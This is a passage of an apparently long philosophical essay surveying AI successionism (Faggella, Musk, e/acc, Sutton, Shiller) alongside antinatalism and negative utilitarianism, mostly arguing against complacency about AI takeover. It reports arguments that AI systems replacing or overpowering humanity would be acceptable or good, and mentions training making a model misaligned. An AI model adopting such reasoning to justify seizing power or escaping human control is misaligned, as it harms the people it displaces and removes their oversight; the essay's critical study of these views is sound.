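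Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humans may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread it much further, and have forms of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he sees little reason to tie all our moral hopes to humanity's "23 chromosomes".

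One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Those who agreed with Faggella did not all want the same thing. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and let the AI direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing. That is a strange consolation, since a library also preserves human writing, and few people would think its survival made up for human extinction.

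Faggella's position is more demanding than the researcher's, because he thinks a successor has to be worthy. When Robert Wright (2026) interviewed him in January, they discussed the traits a worthy successor would need and some kinds of succession to avoid. The writer Scott Alexander also sets conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he considers whether they would have consciousness, art and curiosity.

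A standard like this is a reason for caution. An AI that filled the galaxy with rulers or paperclips would fail it, and so might an AI that was brilliant but felt nothing. Someone would also have to check that the AI met the standard before giving it power, and METR did not think Anthropic's evidence was adequate to confidently rule out misalignment even in today's models. Anyone who wants humanity replaced only by a worthy successor should therefore want to prevent most AI takeovers.

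### What did Musk mean by a "biological bootloader"?

In 2014 Musk said he hoped that humans were not just a "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts up and is not needed after that. In April 2025 Musk wrote that it increasingly appeared that humans were one.

Ginevra Davis starts from these two posts in *The Silicon Man*, a March essay in Arena Magazine. She thinks people can probably do nothing to ensure superintelligence goes well for them, and that Musk gave up after a decade of trying. But she finds some awe in his second post, and argues that being a bootloader isn't necessarily bad. She says people have often done the same for other people, like the immigrants who landed at Ellis Island. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes her as saying that "man evolved to mine the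 silicon".

The immigrants, however, chose to go, and they were helping their own families. Making something also doesn't show that we exist to make it. Humans evolved into creatures that make landmines, but nobody concludes that making landmines is our purpose.

On 5 October Musk appeared to go further, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI, which Musk has sued, read it as a claim that we are building a successor species. Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with the possibility that something better will replace us. Zvi Mowshowitz had formed a similar impression from an earlier interview, which he discusses in *On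 Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk seemed content there as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety.

Musk's later interviews fit the milder reading better, at least on whether humans should survive. He told Tablet that humans should remain as a final safeguard, because they have proved resilient on Earth and nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. His favourite picture of the future comes from Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which very powerful AIs protect people and help them flourish.

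In an October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which 虎嗅网 also translated, Musk doubted that people could keep control of machines far more intelligent than they are. He expected such machines to watch us much as we watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

Musk seems to want humanity to survive but no longer expects it to rule. He argues that people are worth keeping as a backup because digital minds are unproven, but that reason disappears once digital minds have proved themselves. He also says he is on humanity's side and wants AI to protect people's freedom of action, and these reasons don't depend on people being a good backup.

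### Accelerationists who don't mind either way

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Many have ordinary human reasons, such as curing diseases or getting richer, and expect people to survive and enjoy the results. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, has a different reason. Vox quotes him calling e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems.

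The argument borrows from thermodynamics. Some physicists have suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that absorb and use up more of it. Living things do this, industrial civilisations do it on a larger scale, and advanced AI might do it on a scale larger still, so e/acc treats building AI as going along with where the universe is already heading.

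Verdon writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. He isn't asking for humans to die out, but if their survival slowed the growth of intelligence, his argument would give no reason to preserve them.

Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen, not what is worth having. A forest fire uses up energy much faster than the forest did, but that doesn't make the fire better. Verdon's followers also don't need to help the trend towards greater intelligence along if it is guaranteed. If it isn't, people can choose something else, and Verdon needs to say why they shouldn't.

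Some rich and powerful people have associated themselves with e/acc, though it is hard to tell how much of the philosophy they accept. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is a boast about speed, not a view on whether humans should survive.

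### From "inevitable" to "acceptable"

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, defend rapid development by arguing that the technology's course is already fixed, rather than by appealing to physics. They say that inventors working separately often make the same discovery once the groundwork is in place, and that societies that refuse a useful technology tend to lose out to those that adopt it. If so, holding back mostly changes who builds advanced AI and when.

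This claim is about technology and doesn't imply that humans should disappear. Sutton (2026) went further in a February talk, *The future of AI*, saying that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and that people should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

That doesn't follow, because inevitability can make it pointless to resist something without making the thing good. Our parents will inevitably die, but we don't embrace their deaths with a sense of adventure.

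Resistance is pointless only if it would change nothing, and a high probability of takeover isn't enough to show that. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of takeover from 10% to 8% was worth 0.35 points, because a takeover would mean a loss of 17.5 points and 2% of 17.5 is 0.35. Cutting it from 90% to 88% would be worth the same. A person who is nearly sure that AI will take over therefore has as much reason to support the project as an optimist does, provided that the project would lower the chance by two percentage points.

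Sutton's four steps also leave open most of what people care about, including when succession will happen, which AIs will gain power and whether humans will survive. They don't even show that AI will replace us, since augmented humans would fit the conclusion equally well. Sutton himself says the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepts all four steps and still wants to give AI systems good values, much as parents try to teach their children good values without planning their careers.

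The steps are also less certain than they look. The first is true, but countries without a common government have still agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI is far more profitable than those chemicals, so an agreement on AI would be harder to reach and enforce, but the lack of a world government doesn't show that such an agreement is impossible. The fourth step assumes that intelligent beings gain power regardless of what they want. A very capable AI that accepted correction and shutdown might not take power even if it could.

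People also move easily from "I can't stop this" to "nobody can". Musk told Isaacson that no individual could halt the AI race, so he had chosen to take part. That may be true of each person in the race, but if they all reason this way, they help produce the outcome they call inevitable. Teslo describes an employee of a big AI lab who said that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". The employee, who was helping to build the technology, expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He was resigned to this outcome rather than in favour of it, though he thought it much better than everyone dying.

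### Extinction, consent and standards

These people are all called successionists, but they differ greatly on whether humans must die out, whether humans must consent, and whether the successor must meet a standard.

| | Must humans die out? | Must they consent? | Must the successor meet a standard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | No, but he expects them to "fade away" | Not a stated condition, though he urges them to bow out | None beyond being our "progeny" |
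| Page, as others recall him | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sutton | No | Yes, change should be voluntary | No fixed one |
| Faggella | No, but he sees little point in preserving the species as it is | Unclear | Yes, it must be worthy |
| Verdon | No | Not a stated condition | Only greater intelligence |
| Musk in late 2026 | No, he wants them to survive | Not mentioned | Yes, it should protect people |

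None of them says that humans must die out. Davis may come closest, since Teslo reads her as treating our displacement and extinction as a cosmic calling. The others are mostly willing to lose humanity if something they value more continues.

Consent matters more for the worry about complacency, because AI takeover by definition happens against the will of most humans. Anyone who thinks succession must be voluntary has to oppose takeover, including Sutton, if he means what he told Patel. But his wish for consent is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can't meaningfully agree to something that will happen whether they agree or not. If most people refused, he would have to give up either the wish or the claim.

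A demanding standard for the AI would also rule out many takeovers, but not a takeover by an AI that met it. People who require neither consent nor much of a standard have no reason to resist a takeover, and Verdon seems to be one of them.

### People who want to become the successors

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term draws attention away from a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who want to become more than human rather than be replaced by separate AI systems. They want to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers, and they hope to build obedient AI that makes this possible. Altman has argued that merging is how we will survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that digital human minds "might someday help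 humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he says this carries risks.

Torres separates the first step of creating or becoming a new posthuman species from the second step of replacing ordinary humans with it. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is unstable, because powerful posthumans would have no use for the rest of us and would want the resources we consume.

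The complaint about the label is fair, although Samuel's article in Vox distinguishes successionists from transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform our own species. If a few enhanced people took over and left everyone else to die out, the rest would take little comfort in knowing that their successors had once been human. The biologist at the symposium, who expected only a select group to make the transition, seemed untroubled by this.

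But Torres goes too far in counting supporters of enhancement in general as favouring extinction. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, and relies on a prediction about what posthumans would do. Someone can want to live for centuries, or to have a digital copy of their mind, without wanting or expecting humanity to die out. The prediction is also uncertain. Once-human posthumans might still care about friends and relatives who remained human, and laws could protect people who declined to change.

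## Does the moral worth of AI give it a claim to replace people?

Few successionists set out an ethical argument step by step. The philosopher Derek Shiller does so in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, and that use resources more efficiently, we should bring the human race to an end and devote those resources to them. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

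1. People will be able to build artificial minds with whatever morally relevant features they choose, such as consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and frailties, so these creatures could have much better lives than we do.
3. When we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if different beings will then exist.
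4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of the same land, energy and effort.
5. Attachment to our own species is not a weighty reason to refuse.

Shiller thinks people are often callous and cruel, but his main complaint is that human lives go worse than they could. We age, fall ill and want things we can't have, because evolution selected for survival, not happiness.

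He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would disappear because people chose to have artificial children, or because each generation was smaller than the last. He leaves open whether we are obliged to do this, saying only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do. Individuals might still have a right to children of their own.

Someone could therefore accept all five steps and still oppose AI takeover. But Shiller also finds "something selfish" in the fear that we might fail to control AI that is smarter than us. A reader who remembered that remark and forgot the ban on force might well be less inclined to resist a takeover.

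### Would the successors have better lives?

Shiller assumes, without much argument, that people could build conscious minds. He points out that artificial networks already do some of what neurons do, and suggests that if a machine acted just as we do, we would feel considerable pressure to believe it had experiences too. He accepts that this is debatable.

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten goes through what a successor would need, and he doubts that AI would have it by default:

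- **Consciousness.** Its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. Perhaps anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious, but perhaps only a few ways of processing information produce experience. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and Alexander noted in 2024 that existing AIs had nothing resembling them.
- **Individuality.** Millions of copies of a model can run at once, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
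- **Art and curiosity.** Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. Art and music may come largely from the urge to impress others, and an AI that was not one individual among many might have no such urge. Training that ruthlessly rewarded a single goal could also remove them.

Consciousness probably matters most to the moral worth of AI. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) asks how many people would want extra years of life if they had to spend them like sleepwalkers, acquiring great knowledge or finishing a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Few would, which suggests that achievements are worth little if nobody experiences anything.

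*AI Successors Worth Creating?* responds to *Human Extinction and AI*, in which Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should want AI successors only in case a disaster such as runaway climate change ends our species. They also suggest that even an AI that wiped us out might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. The commentary considers this unlikely, because people would have designed such a system as a tool and had no reason to give it the qualities that make a life worth living.

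The same difficulty affects Shiller's argument. He imagines designers who choose a creature's traits for the creature's own good, whereas companies choose traits that customers will pay for. Companies also can't choose traits reliably, since training a model on insecure code was enough to make it praise dictators. Shiller can fairly answer that his thesis applies only once people have the necessary skill, but then it doesn't support replacement by AI systems that people built without that skill.

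### Is there a duty to create better beings?

A being has moral worth if its interests matter for its own sake. If an AI had moral worth, its makers would have duties to it, much as parents have duties to their daughter. A couple who decide not to have a daughter have not neglected her, because she doesn't exist. Likewise, a company would owe relief to a suffering AI it had built, but it owes nothing to the AIs it never built.

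This distinction defeats the simple argument that we must let AI replace us because it could be happier than we are. Shiller has a better argument, which compares two inhabited futures.

Shiller starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. Most of the people who suffered would not have existed without this policy, because a century of cheap fuel changes who meets whom and when they have children. If their lives were still worth living, the policy would not have made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most of us still think the policy would be wrong, so we seem to believe that it is wrong to choose a future with less well-being over one with more, regardless of who lives in each. Shiller argues that we should then also accept a duty to choose a better future when we can do so with little sacrifice.

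One might object that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller is suspicious of that distinction and says it is hard to apply here. If every choice leads to different people existing, there is no fixed level of well-being for a choice to raise or lower. He adds that most large policies will both help and harm future people, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly ever adopt one.

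Another explanation of why it is wrong to wreck the climate is that doing so mistreats the people who later live with the damage. Suppose a government buries leaking barrels of poison where a town will later be built. The people who drink the water have a complaint about how the government treated them, even if the town would never have existed without the dump. But a healthy child born into an ordinary human family has no such complaint just because someone could have built a happier robot. On this view, our duty not to ruin the future doesn't require us to fill it with the best possible inhabitants.

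One problem with this explanation is that it must account for how an act can wrong people who owe their existence to it and are glad to be alive. It also seems incomplete. If we could make our descendants much happier by planting some trees, most people would think we had a good reason to plant them. Shiller is probably right that we have some reason to prefer the better future, but other reasons can outweigh it.

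How much people would lose by being replaced is also unclear. Shiller expects the last humans to live comfortably in the company of their artificial children. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making them could give our lives more meaning, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after we die. But this doesn't give us a reason to stop having human offspring. For people who want grandchildren, or want their language or religion to survive, the end of humanity would be a very great loss.

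Shiller could reply that the sacrifice only has to be small relative to the benefits, which would go to every later generation. But almost any sacrifice is small compared with an endless utopia, so on this reading the principle requires far more than the modest climate rule from which he derived it. It would also require the successors to let themselves be replaced whenever somebody designed a better model.

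### Is favouring humans a prejudice?

Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. The philosopher Peter Singer made this comparison famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer credited the word "speciesism" to Ryder. He was writing about animals, but the point extends easily to AI. If a machine could feel pain, it would be hard to justify ignoring that pain because the machine was made of silicon.

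Shiller needs the stronger conclusion that it is wrong for people to give much weight to their wish for a future with humans in it. Some opponents of succession answer by comparing humanity to a family. A mother would not let anyone kill or sterilise her son so that a smarter, kinder and happier person could take his place, even if she did not think he was an especially good son. These opponents can accept that humanity will change, as long as each generation approves of the next and nobody is pushed aside.

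The example is persuasive, but much of our reaction to it has nothing to do with family, because killing or sterilising a stranger's son would also be wrong. Suppose instead that the son and his wife freely decide to raise an artificial child. His mother may be very disappointed, but it is hard to say that they have wronged her. It is also generally hard to defend a preference on the ground that it comes naturally, since many people feel a natural urge to hurt their enemies and work hard to suppress it.

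The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a deeper defence of favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains and supports it in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. He held that humans matter more to us. Critics who say that rationality or the capacity to suffer is what counts are in the same position, because those things also matter to us and not to the universe.

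Williams also thought that favouring humans usually differs from racism. Racists tend to back up their preference with false claims, for instance about intelligence, whereas the reason "It's a human being" seems to need no such support. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. That is a good objection, and Williams conceded that favouring humans might still be a prejudice despite this difference.

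Williams tested the critics by imagining aliens who are wiser and better than us and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He suspected that anyone who valued only wisdom and goodness would collaborate with them. Singer replied that we should be on "the side that does what is right", though he thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary. Savulescu accepted that people could resist out of self-interest, but wrote that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". As Grau points out, an appeal to self-interest leaves open whether resistance would be morally right.

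Alexander's answer to a similar case is more convincing. He imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Larry Page would want to fight back. He also asks whether Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His objection to the aliens rests on rights to life, liberty and property. Conscious AIs could have these rights too, so someone who resists a violent takeover on this ground is not favouring humans.

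Partiality matters more when nobody is using force, such as when people decide what kind of children to have or where to spend money. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) try to work out how much partiality is reasonable. You may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but sharing a race with one stranger doesn't justify saving him instead of two others. Loyalty is therefore defensible only if it rests on a relationship that is itself valuable.

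They then consider a fire in which you can save only one of two victims. If one is a permanently unconscious human and the other is a kindly alien with a mind like ours, they think you should save the alien. If the human is conscious too, it seems acceptable to choose the human. They suggest this is because humans share a history of developing the abilities that set them apart from other animals. But they consider this a weak reason, which counts only after we have met our duties to other persons, human or not.

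If that is right, loyalty to humanity could not justify neglecting conscious AIs that already exist. It might still justify having human children instead of building AIs, because an AI that nobody has built does not need help.

It is also uncertain who would count as one of us. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and expects that we wouldn't much care. He takes this to show that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still think of these people as human, because the everyday idea of humanity does not depend on genes. If so, loyalty to humanity might one day extend to AIs that had shared our lives for long enough.

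The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of attachment. He thought that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. If we could build a finer Great Pyramid only by demolishing the old one, we might reasonably keep the old one. Cohen also didn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, because he saw them as part of the whole that we cherish. He admitted that a large enough gain could justify replacement. Pugh and colleagues worry that his view is just a bias towards whatever already exists.

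Even so, Cohen and Williams show that someone can have a low opinion of people and still want them to survive. Williams believed there were "many things to loathe about human beings", but he did not think their loyalty to one another was one of them. He also warned that hopes of self-improvement can come "dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

### Why not live alongside AI?

People often don't have to choose between humans and AI. A refugee has a claim to safety and fair treatment, but not to her neighbour's house. If AIs had moral worth, people might have to stop deleting them at will or making them work without consent, and mistreated AIs might be entitled to resist. But moral worth would not give AIs a right to displace people who had done them no harm, or to rule over everyone.

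Shiller's main reply is that resources are limited. Human bodies need food and space, and people have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. Medicine and genetic engineering might make us healthier and kinder, but he expects improving humans to be harder than designing replacements from scratch, and improved humans would still need food. If human diversity is valuable, he would accept keeping a "token number" of people in small communities.

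Invented figures can show when this reply is strong. Suppose a human life has a value of 50 and uses one unit of resources, while an artificial life has a value of 90 and uses a tenth of a unit. Each unit of resources then produces a value of 50 if it supports human lives and 900 if it supports artificial ones.

| Share of resources kept for humans | Total value from 100 units |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5,000 |
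| 50% | 47,500 |
| 1% | 89,150 |
| None | 90,000 |

If everyone had to live on Earth and humans kept half of it, sharing would greatly reduce the total value. If humans kept 1% of all resources, sharing would reduce it by less than 1%. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so artificial minds that could live elsewhere would lose very little by leaving it to us. Little value would therefore be lost in Bales's case, where humans flourish on Earth while AIs use the rest of the galaxy, although humans would have no say in what the AIs built.

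Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would still object to losing that last 1%. But applied among humans, her reasoning implies that families who are gloomy by temperament, or who need expensive medical care, should have no children and leave their share of resources to people who turn them into happiness more efficiently. Few of us would accept that, even if nobody forced these families to comply. Shiller considers replacing all animal life on Earth about as plausible as replacing only humans, and it would end the suffering of wild animals.

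The resource problem would be much harder if people had already created a trillion conscious AIs that needed electricity to survive. The AIs' needs would be real, and eight billion humans could not simply insist that their own came first. But those needs would exist only because somebody had created the AIs. Human institutions can limit the number of such minds to what everyone can support while they still control how many are created, but they would lose that control after an AI takeover.

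## Do misanthropy, antinatalism and concern about suffering lead to welcoming extinction?

Shiller wants humanity to make way for better minds. Some other philosophers think it might be good for humanity to disappear even if nothing replaced it. They may think that people do too much harm, that existence harms whoever comes into it, or that preventing suffering has priority over everything else. Most defenders of these views reject killing, and some have reasons to dread an AI civilisation that don't apply to more optimistic people. Such views therefore need not lead someone to hope for an AI takeover, or even to be indifferent to one.

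### Misanthropy as a verdict

Philosophers who defend misanthropy usually mean a negative verdict on the moral condition of humanity as a whole, not hatred of people. David E. Cooper described it this way in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018). Later writers accepted his account, according to Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes*, though some still defend the older idea that misanthropy is hatred.

Cooper's evidence is how people treat animals. The philosopher Ian James Kidd explains in *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity* that Cooper finds five clusters of vices in this treatment and thinks they are entrenched in human institutions and ways of life. Cooper is therefore judging humankind, not each person, so someone could agree with him and still be fond of nearly everyone she knows.

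Kidd's *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* describes four responses to a misanthropic verdict on humanity. The Enemy turns against humanity, the Fugitive withdraws from it, the Activist tries to transform it, and the Quietist looks for a way to live with its failings without much hope of curing them. Only the Enemy has an obvious motive to welcome an AI takeover. The Fugitive and the Quietist seem more likely to be complacent about one, because they have already given up on changing how the world is run. An Activist might work harder than most people on AI safety.

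Kidd (2020), in *Philosophical Misanthropy*, places antinatalists and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement at the extreme end, among those who "urge and await the end of our species". Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring new people into existence. Its best-known defender, David Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, reaches it from a low opinion of humanity:

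1. If a species does enormous harm, and will probably go on doing it, we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of that species.
2. Humans do enormous harm, because they make other people and animals suffer and die on a huge scale.
3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty is one that a good enough reason can override. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* reviews Benatar's evidence for the second premise, which includes genocides, everyday cruelty and damage to the environment. By his figures, people slaughter over 63 billion land animals for food every year and kill about 104 billion aquatic ones. He estimates that an average meat eater eats at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

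One objection is that people also do a lot of good. Benatar replies that this good has to outweigh the harm they do to animals as well as to other people. He doesn't count benefits to future generations, because those generations would not exist if everyone fulfilled their duty not to have children. He also doubts that a couple could know in advance that their own child would be an exception.

The argument depends on how people behave now. If they gave up factory farming and did much less damage to the environment, the second premise would be far weaker, and so would the duty.

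Benatar asks people only to refrain from having children themselves. His first premise does not require anyone to kill members of a harmful species, or even to stop them from breeding. To support it, he imagines people breeding an animal as destructive as humans, and expects that we would condemn the breeders. AI companies could be in the breeders' position. If an AI were likely to cause vast suffering, anyone who accepts Benatar's premise should object to building it for the same reason they object to having children.

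### Would extinction be a tragedy?

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (New York Times, 2018), Todd May goes further than Benatar's misanthropic argument by asking whether the world would be better without us. He tentatively suggests that extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to a tragic hero such as King Lear, who does serious wrong but still has our sympathy.

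May counts as wrong what people do to other animals through climate change, the spread of human settlement and factory farming, and he sees no reason to expect that these will diminish. He weighs this against things that only humans bring to the planet, such as art, science and an advanced capacity for wonder.

To compare the two, he asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. He argues that if human art is not worth even one human life, it can hardly be worth the torment of so many animals, unless animals count for almost nothing.

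May says that this torment would outweigh any good that came from humanity's survival, but he discusses only humanity's special achievements. He leaves out the ordinary happiness of future people, such as their enjoyment of friendships and meals. Someone who counted this happiness might reach a different conclusion, even if she cared about animals as much as he does.

The Current Affairs article *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replies more simply that humans could stop destroying the world instead of concluding that they inevitably will destroy it. May's pessimism is a forecast for which he gives little evidence beyond the current trend.

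May's essay also compares a world with people to a world without them, but an AI takeover might produce a world that is neither human nor wild. An AI gathering energy and metals could strip the forests faster than people have. His argument would support a takeover only if the AI treated animals better than we do.

May does not conclude that anyone should die. Asked whether people now alive ought to end their lives for the sake of animals, he says he has no final answer, but he points out that they have much to lose and that their deaths would cause great suffering. People who never come to exist lose nothing. May later wrote the book *Should We Go Extinct?* on the subject. In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, he introduces it with another question about whether to create someone, asking readers to imagine learning that a child they planned to have would grow up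 to do irreparable harm.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar is better known for a second argument, which would apply even if people never behaved badly. *Every Conceivable Harm* states it as four claims about pleasure and pain, which serve as examples of benefits and harms in general. Pain is bad, and pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it. But the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody.

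| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

In the first row, never existing is better. In the second row, Benatar sees no advantage either way, because a person who never exists doesn't miss the pleasure. He concludes that never existing has one advantage and no disadvantages, so coming into existence is always a harm.

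On Benatar's view, any pain in a life makes it better never to have existed, however much pleasure the life contains. Suppose a woman's life would contain 1,000 units of pleasure and one unit of pain. Never existing, he argues, would spare her the pain without depriving her of anything, so it would have been better for her not to exist. Most people would instead subtract the pain from the pleasure and conclude that her life is worth 999 units.

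He defends the asymmetry by arguing that it explains several things most of us believe. It would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but a couple who could have a happy child have no duty to do so. We are sad about people who suffer in distant countries, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty planet.

Critics offer other explanations for these beliefs. David DeGrazia suggests that our duties not to harm people are much stronger than our duties to benefit them. Thaddeus Metz proposes a symmetrical table, in which the absence of pain is merely "not bad" and the absence of pleasure merely "not good". Benatar replies, with some justification, that a symmetrical table can't explain why our judgements are asymmetrical.

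Elizabeth Harman's objection, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to answer. The absence of pain on an empty planet may make the universe better, but it can't be good *for* anyone, because nobody is there. To show that existence harms the person who exists, Benatar needs the absence of pain to be good for that person. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, similarly accepts an asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

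Benatar also argues that life is much worse than people think. He says we misjudge our lives because we remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adjust our hopes to our circumstances and compare our lives with other people's. DeGrazia answers that many people are glad to be alive, and that this may itself be evidence that their lives go well.

If Benatar is right, his conclusion applies to every being that can feel. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes him as preferring "no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". He therefore disagrees with the successionists who hope that AI will fill the galaxy with blissful minds, because he would see each of those minds as harmed by being created. He should object less to a galaxy of machines that feel nothing, an outcome Scott Alexander fears might be a total loss.

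### Ending births and ending lives

Benatar wants humanity to die out eventually, but the abstract of *Better Never to Have Been* (Benatar, 2006) says that extinction would be better if it came about "as a result of there being no new people". The method matters to him because he distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. Similarly, a woman might never have applied for a job if she had known what it was like, but she may have good reason to stay once she has colleagues, a pension and unfinished projects.

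In an article for The Philosophical Salon, Benatar argues against killing. He considers death a serious harm, so there is "no cost-free way out of existence", whereas never existing harms no one. He also thinks that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves whether death would be worse than continuing to live. He defends a legal right to have children, although he thinks it is wrong to have them.

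An AI that killed everyone or sterilised people by force would therefore violate rights he considers important. If an AI seized power without doing either, his antinatalism would have less bearing on the takeover, apart from any worry about new conscious beings the AI might create.

Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, challenges one part of this defence. Leak accepts Benatar's claim that death is bad when it deprives people of good things, but points out that it also spares them bad things. Suppose the rest of a man's life would be worth −20, but his cheerful outlook adds 30. The total is then 10, so death would be a loss. Benatar allows for such cases, but only when a life is just below the line at which it is worth continuing. Since he describes most lives as very bad, Leak argues, he should think that most people are too far below that line for cheerfulness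 to make their lives worth continuing, and that death would be good for them overall. Leak argues that Benatar's other claim, that death is bad because it annihilates a person, does not avoid this result either.

Leak is discussing whether death is good or bad for the person who dies, not how anyone should act. Even if it might be better for a man to leave his wife, his neighbour would have no right to separate them. So Benatar could lose this argument and still oppose killing, though his opposition would then rest more heavily on rights. Someone who shared his pessimism about life but cared nothing for rights would not have that reason to reject killing people for their own good.

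Antinatalism has been linked to at least one attack. On 17 May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The US Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributed the attack to his antinatalism and "pro-mortalism", a view in favour of death. He was highly unrepresentative of antinatalists. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism, describes his ideology, efilism, as a niche and radical variant of antinatalism, and Benatar has repeatedly opposed violence in pursuit of antinatalist aims.

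### The world-destruction objection

Suffering-focused ethics gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Its most extreme form is negative utilitarianism, the view that only minimising suffering matters morally. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness.

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Some people are certain to suffer if humanity survives, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering. Negative utilitarianism therefore seems to imply that the ruler should use it, and most readers conclude that the theory is false.

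The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for his own theory three years earlier, Simon Knutsson notes in *The world destruction argument* (2019). Knutsson accepts that negative utilitarianism can imply that killing everyone is right, but argues that traditional utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, can too. Under the traditional theory, it would be right to kill us all and replace us with beings, such as sentient machines, whose total was slightly higher.

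Some invented figures show how the two theories differ.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans survive | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentient machines kill and replace us | 150 | 60 | 90 |

A traditional utilitarian ranks the outcomes by the last column, which puts the machines first and the empty world last. A negative utilitarian counts only suffering, so she prefers the empty world and ranks the machines last, since they suffer more than we do. If those are the likely outcomes, she has more reason than the traditional utilitarian to fear an AI takeover.

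Negative utilitarianism would require painlessly killing everyone in a near-perfect world to prevent one mild headache, and traditional utilitarianism would require killing everyone in a world without suffering if their replacements would be very slightly happier.

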